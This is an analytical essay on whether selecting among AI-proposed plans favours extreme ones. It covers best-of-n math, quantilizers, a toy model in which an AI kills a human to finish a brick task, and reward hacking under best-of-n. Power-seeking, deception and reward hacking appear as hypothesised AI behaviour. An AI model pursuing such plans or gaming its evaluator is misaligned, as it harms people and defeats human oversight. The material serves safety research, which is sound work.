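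Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects to the picture of an AI that pursues one narrow goal at any cost. In a passage quoted in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that models instead inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations", but he doesn't conclude that there is no danger. The passage comes from his January 2026 essay, which warns that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*.

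*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* relies on experience with models that remain "really nice and somewhat naive" even though developers have put them under increasing pressure from reinforcement learning. This is evidence about those models doing the tasks they were given at the time.

Rob Bensinger takes the other side in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). His example of a very hard goal is whole-brain emulation, running a copy of a human brain on a computer. He imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, and knowing only that it would achieve this goal. He expects that carrying it out would kill everyone, because a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes possible threats. On this view, the danger comes from the difficulty of the task, whatever the motives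 of the system that wrote the plan.

Bensinger thinks imitating humans would not help a system capable of such feats. A program can predict people without resembling them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without resembling a cloud. He therefore rejects premise 1 for very capable systems, and his point about resources is a reason to believe premise 4. The argument from Go assumes premise 1 and is meant to reach a similar conclusion from selection alone.

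Commenters on his post dispute both claims. The AI researcher Quintin Pope points out that humans are also products of search processes, and their plans don't look like random ones. He adds that training on human data gives networks at least somewhat human-like biases. Another commenter doubts that most successful plans would be lethal, because there may be far more harmless plans even if each lethal one is more likely to succeed. A third expects such models to be dangerous in much the same ways as humans, with some changes in "the price of things".

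A defender of Bensinger argues more modestly that human plans have features that come from human biology and culture, that a large neural network will lack those features, and that its plans will therefore differ from any person's far more than two people's plans differ from each other. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes an intermediate position, arguing that AI systems with strange motives might behave well enough, as image classifiers often do despite making mistakes no human would make, but that relying on such motives to make the systems turn down chances to gain power "seems extremely dangerous".

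*Foom & Doom 2* predicts that the problem will return with a different kind of AI, because reinforcement learning will use goals written in computer code rather than natural language. If so, evidence from today's language models will be a poor guide. None of these writers measured how often a model proposes extreme plans or how often selection picks them, but some of the disagreement depends on quantities that anyone can calculate.

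### How many proposals it takes

Suppose a model proposes a certain plan with probability p each time, independently of its other proposals. The chance that n proposals all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them is the plan is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The middle column below shows the result for a plan as rare as Move 37 (p = 1/10,000). The last column shows the KL divergence of best-of-n from the model, which measures how much selection changes the output distribution overall.

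| Proposals drawn (n) | Chance that the rare plan is among them | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.2 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 10.5 |

Best-of-n can only return a plan it has drawn, so the middle column is also the highest chance that it returns the rare one. That chance is never more than n × p. This limit holds for any evaluator, even one that always prefers the rare plan, and for a whole category of plans as well as a single one. If all extreme plans together make up one proposal in 10,000, choosing the best of ten will return one of them at most 1 time in 1,000.

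*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes where the proposals selected by best-of-n come from. Let u be a proposal's rank by score among everything the model might propose, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a proposal at rank u by n · u^(n−1), which is at most n and is close to n only near the top. With 64 draws, almost half of the selected proposals come from the top 1% of scores.

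The same multiplier gives the last column of the table. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, study the formula

log(n) − (n − 1)/n

and find it accurate when the model has many more possible answers than n. With fewer answers, the true divergence levels off, since selection soon returns the same best answer every time.

A limit on KL divergence protects much less against rare plans than a limit on the multiplier. Best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.4 and picks the plan from the table at most 0.1% of the time. Another system with the same divergence could pick it about 21% of the time and otherwise behave exactly like the model, because KL divergence is an average and can be modest even when one plan becomes far more likely. So a penalty like the one Jacob and colleagues used in Go, chess and Diplomacy could keep a system close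 to human behaviour on average while it chose an extreme plan one time in five.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed an AI design that limits the multiplier. The design needs a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one, and a measure of how useful each action is. The system ranks the actions by usefulness and then picks at random, according to the base probabilities, from the top fraction q. Taylor calls this system a q-quantilizer. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it comes to always take the most useful action.

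Within the top fraction, the quantilizer divides each base probability by q so that they add up to 1. Writing D(a) for the base probability of action a and Q(a) for the quantilizer's, this means

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now suppose each action has some hidden cost c(a), zero or more, that the usefulness measure leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (average cost under the base distribution) / q

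According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the average cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and the average cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that. These limits hold even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy under the same limit does better on the usefulness measure.

The multiplier for best-of-n is at most n, so the same bound covers it, with n in place of 1/q. In the invented five-move position, where E is the strong move that humans play once in 1,000 times, the two methods behave much alike:

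| Method | Plays A (human favourite) | Plays B | Plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw from the human prior | 60% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Best of 10 | 5.6% | 93.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Best of 100 | 0% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Best of 1,000 | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.001-quantilizer | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Moderate selection mostly replaces A with B, a good move that humans already play a quarter of the time. This is how Taylor hoped a quantilizer would behave. MIRI's example is a system asked to reduce cancer that could do so by giving people some other fatal disease. If that plan is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, even if it scores highest on the badly written goal. The same applies to seizing resources, or to handing the decision to another AI that would pursue the goal by any means.

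But the bound limits useful rare plans as strictly as harmful ones. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes this point about a language model prompted to answer as a good person would. A single sample is "really unlikely to take over the world", and equally unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Drawing more samples makes both more likely. A commenter replies that quantilizers only need to be safer than an AI that optimises without a human-like starting point, not safer than the model they sample from.

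The bound also assumes that the base distribution is fairly safe, but human text describes many actions that people would not want taken. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a model asked for the work of an extremely capable biologist might, in an unlikely sample, write as a deceptive AI pretending to be one. Premise 2 requires such samples to be rare, but drawing a thousand samples makes a one-in-a-million output up to a thousand times more likely.

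MIRI mentions another weakness, which arises when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. The base distribution may then look harmless because its hidden benefits offset its hidden harms, but selection can keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilizers give the best guarantee only if the benefits missing from the score have an upper limit. If only the harms missing from the score are limited, either plain imitation or maximising the score gives the best guarantee. If neither the benefits nor the harms are limited, plain imitation gives the best guarantee.

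Carey also tested the idea on three tasks in which the score differed from the real goal. In one, the score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, while the real goal was to stay upright and move ahead. Programs that maximised the score did badly on all three real goals, and the quantilizers beat them every time. The strictest quantilizer was also much better at hopping than a program that imitated the human demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, a driving problem and a pinball game. Only the pinball game met the condition for the guarantee.

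### When ordinary plans rarely succeed

How many proposals a system needs depends on how hard the task is. Suppose it draws plans until one works and uses that one. If each draw has a probability s of being an ordinary plan that works, and p of being an extreme plan that works, the plan it uses is extreme with probability

p / (p + s)

The number of draws doesn't appear in this formula. Here are three invented tasks, in which the model proposes a working extreme plan once in a million draws:

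| Ordinary plan works | Draws needed on average | Chance that the plan used is extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 draw in 10 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

The human-like prior works as its defenders hope on the easy task, but on the hardest task the system almost always ends up with an extreme plan, because it almost never draws an ordinary one that works. So the dispute between Bensinger and his critics is largely about whether, as tasks get harder, ordinary plans that work become rare faster than extreme plans that work.

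*The murderous shortcut* describes a toy model in which an AI has to place N toy bricks in a row while a human is present. At each step, the AI places a normal brick with probability 1/4, places a wobbly one with probability 1/4, and does nothing about half the time. Safety training has left a probability of only 10^−20 that it presses a button that kills the human and also places a normal brick. Training for capability then ensures that the AI completes the row, which the model represents by considering only the sequences that succeed.

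In one version, both kinds of brick are fine. Killing the human gains the AI almost nothing, and murder becomes likely only when the row has about 10^20 bricks. In the other version, the human knocks the row over if the AI uses a wobbly brick, so the AI has one successful choice at each step if the human is alive and two if the human is dead. Each extra brick therefore doubles the ratio of successful sequences with a murder to those without one. Sixty-six doublings offset a factor of about 10^20, and with 75 bricks the AI kills the human in more than 99% of the successful sequences.

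This shows that a tiny prior probability keeps an extreme action rare if the action helps only once. If the action makes every later step easier, its probability grows exponentially with the number of steps. The model assumes that real plans to gain power work this way. The example given in support is an AI that copies itself onto 1,000 servers and can do more from then on.

The model also assumes that the AI finds a successful sequence. Drawing whole sequences at random would not find one at 75 bricks, because even the successful sequences with a murder come up only about once in 10^42 draws. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem because it can only strengthen actions that the system sometimes takes, and an action with a probability of 10^−20 would never come up. A system might still learn to take such an action gradually, if training rewards milder misconduct that it does sometimes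 commit.

### Choosing step by step

The limits so far apply to a single selection among whole plans. Many systems instead select repeatedly, keeping a promising start and building on it, which multiplies the limits.

If a plan has three steps and the model proposes each one once in 10,000 tries, scoring each step separately cuts the samples needed from about 10^12 to about 30,000. AlphaEvolve gained in this way by building on each improvement it found.

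In general, taking the best of n proposals at each of k steps uses n × k draws and can multiply the probability of a complete plan by as much as n^k. Taking the best of ten at each of 20 steps uses 200 draws and can multiply the probability by up to 10^20, while choosing once among 200 whole plans can multiply it by at most 200. This is one way to understand MIRI's warning that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee is nearly worthless for a sequence of 20 decisions, even though the quantilizer seems cautious.

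AlphaGo could choose step by step because its value network evaluated the position after each move. To do the same for plans, an evaluator has to recognise a good first step before the later steps exist. That may be hard for extreme plans such as deception, because the early stages usually bring risk and no visible progress, and an evaluator that rewards only visible progress would reject them. But AlphaGo's value network learned from the results of complete games, and an evaluator that also learns from final results can learn to score a step highly even if its benefit arrives much later.

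Repeated selection can also build an unusual plan out of ordinary steps. Twelve steps that each have a probability of one in ten make a plan with a probability of 10^−12, and a filter that blocks improbable steps would let every one of them through. Blocking improbable plans instead wouldn't help, because almost any long plan, even a dull one, is extremely improbable as a whole, so somebody has to judge what the plan would do.

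Training a model on its own selected output also compounds the effect. In the invented Go position, three rounds of AlphaGo Zero's training raised the probability of move E from 0.001 to 0.73. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes something similar for research. The system would always imitate a fairly good biologist, but its model of a fairly good biologist would improve over time. He doesn't know whether this would be safer than asking directly for superhuman work. Someone replied that a path of small improvements could still lead from an average human to a dangerous system.

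### Where Go differs from planning

Go has exact rules, and every finished game has a winner, so a program can try a move millions of times and learn whether it wins. Nobody can test a business strategy or a plan for a government this way. A search over such plans has to depend on estimates, which makes it less able to find the extreme plans that work. Mathematics and programming do have exact checks, and search there has already produced results that people had missed for decades.

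An exact check can also miss side effects. A winning move in Go has none, so it is simply the right move, but code that passes its tests may still delete somebody's files. Bensinger notes that AlphaGo can consider only sequences of Go positions. Its search could find a move as strange as Move 37, but it could not have considered distracting Lee Sedol or tampering with the clock. An AI agent with internet access has a much wider choice of actions, and its score may cover few of their consequences.

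AlphaGo's evaluator learned from games the program played against itself, so it was also not trained to agree with human opinion. Developers train many reward models on people's judgements of answers, and these models should give a low score to a plan that would horrify the people who made those judgements. This is a safeguard against premise 4, but only for systems whose evaluators learn this way. A system trained on whether tests passed or money arrived has an evaluator more like AlphaGo's. A reward model may also have been trained on very few extreme plans, which would make its scores for them unreliable.

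Move 37 was also rare for a different reason than fraud or murder is. It was a familiar technique, but strong players avoided using it so far from the edge because they thought it gave away too much, and they were probably wrong. People avoid fraud and murder mostly because they are wrong and because others would stop or punish them, not because they have misjudged how well these acts work. An action's low probability in human behaviour can therefore be evidence of harm that a score for effectiveness leaves out, which is a good reason to penalise a system for leaving the human distribution.

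The same fact also makes premise 4 more plausible for plans than for Go moves. Thousands of professionals had searched for better Go moves for centuries and seem to have missed few. But people knowingly leave some effective plans unused. An evaluator that measures only success would rate these plans above the ones people choose, provided they still work once everyone else has responded. Extreme plans provoke resistance, so many would fail, though nobody has measured how many.

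### Selecting on a score that can be wrong

The argument so far has assumed that a plan with a high score will work. KataGo lost to the ring attack because its evaluator was badly wrong about unusual positions. Selection can make such errors worse, because it picks the plan with the highest score, which may not be the best plan. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the term "hacking threshold" for the point at which more selection starts to lower the true quality of the results.

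Gui and colleagues looked for such a point in best-of-n. They had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, scored the answers with four reward models, and calculated how often the top-scoring answer was correct for different values of n. When the reward models could see the question along with the answer, accuracy did not clearly decline for any of them at up to 256 draws.

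One of them, called Tulu, did decline when it was given only the answers. Selection worked best with four draws, and by 256 draws the share of correct choices had fallen by about 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 3 to 9. The missing question doesn't seem to explain this, because the researchers found no clear decline when they kept the usual format and hid only the question's text. They suspect that the reward model failed because the format changed, which would make the failure quite specific.

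They also examined public data for 13 reward models on five kinds of task, a total of 65 combinations, with 32 answers to each question. In six combinations, all in code generation, the highest-scoring answers were worse than the average answer. For three of these reward models, any selection by score made the results worse. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 8 to 17 percentage points. In the other 59 combinations, top scores still indicated better answers, so over-optimisation was uncommon here, though severe where it occurred.

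Gui and colleagues explain mathematically why the outcome varies so much. They treat each score as the true quality plus an error. If very large errors are extremely rare, as with the bell curve, the highest scores keep going to better answers however many the system draws. If large errors are more common, the top scores eventually come from the largest errors, and selection is no better than picking at random. It can be worse than random if the errors are largest for the worst answers.

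That last case is worrying for extreme plans, since an evaluator is likely to make its largest errors on plans unlike those it has learned from. A system that chose such a plan might then fail badly at its task. The danger in premise 4 is different, because there the extreme plan works.

Testing can easily miss an error of this kind. If an evaluator is wrong only about the top-scoring 1 in 10,000 proposals, the best of 256 draws will be one of those proposals about 2.5% of the time, and the best of 10,000 about 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that selection will keep helping beyond the largest number of draws anyone has tested.
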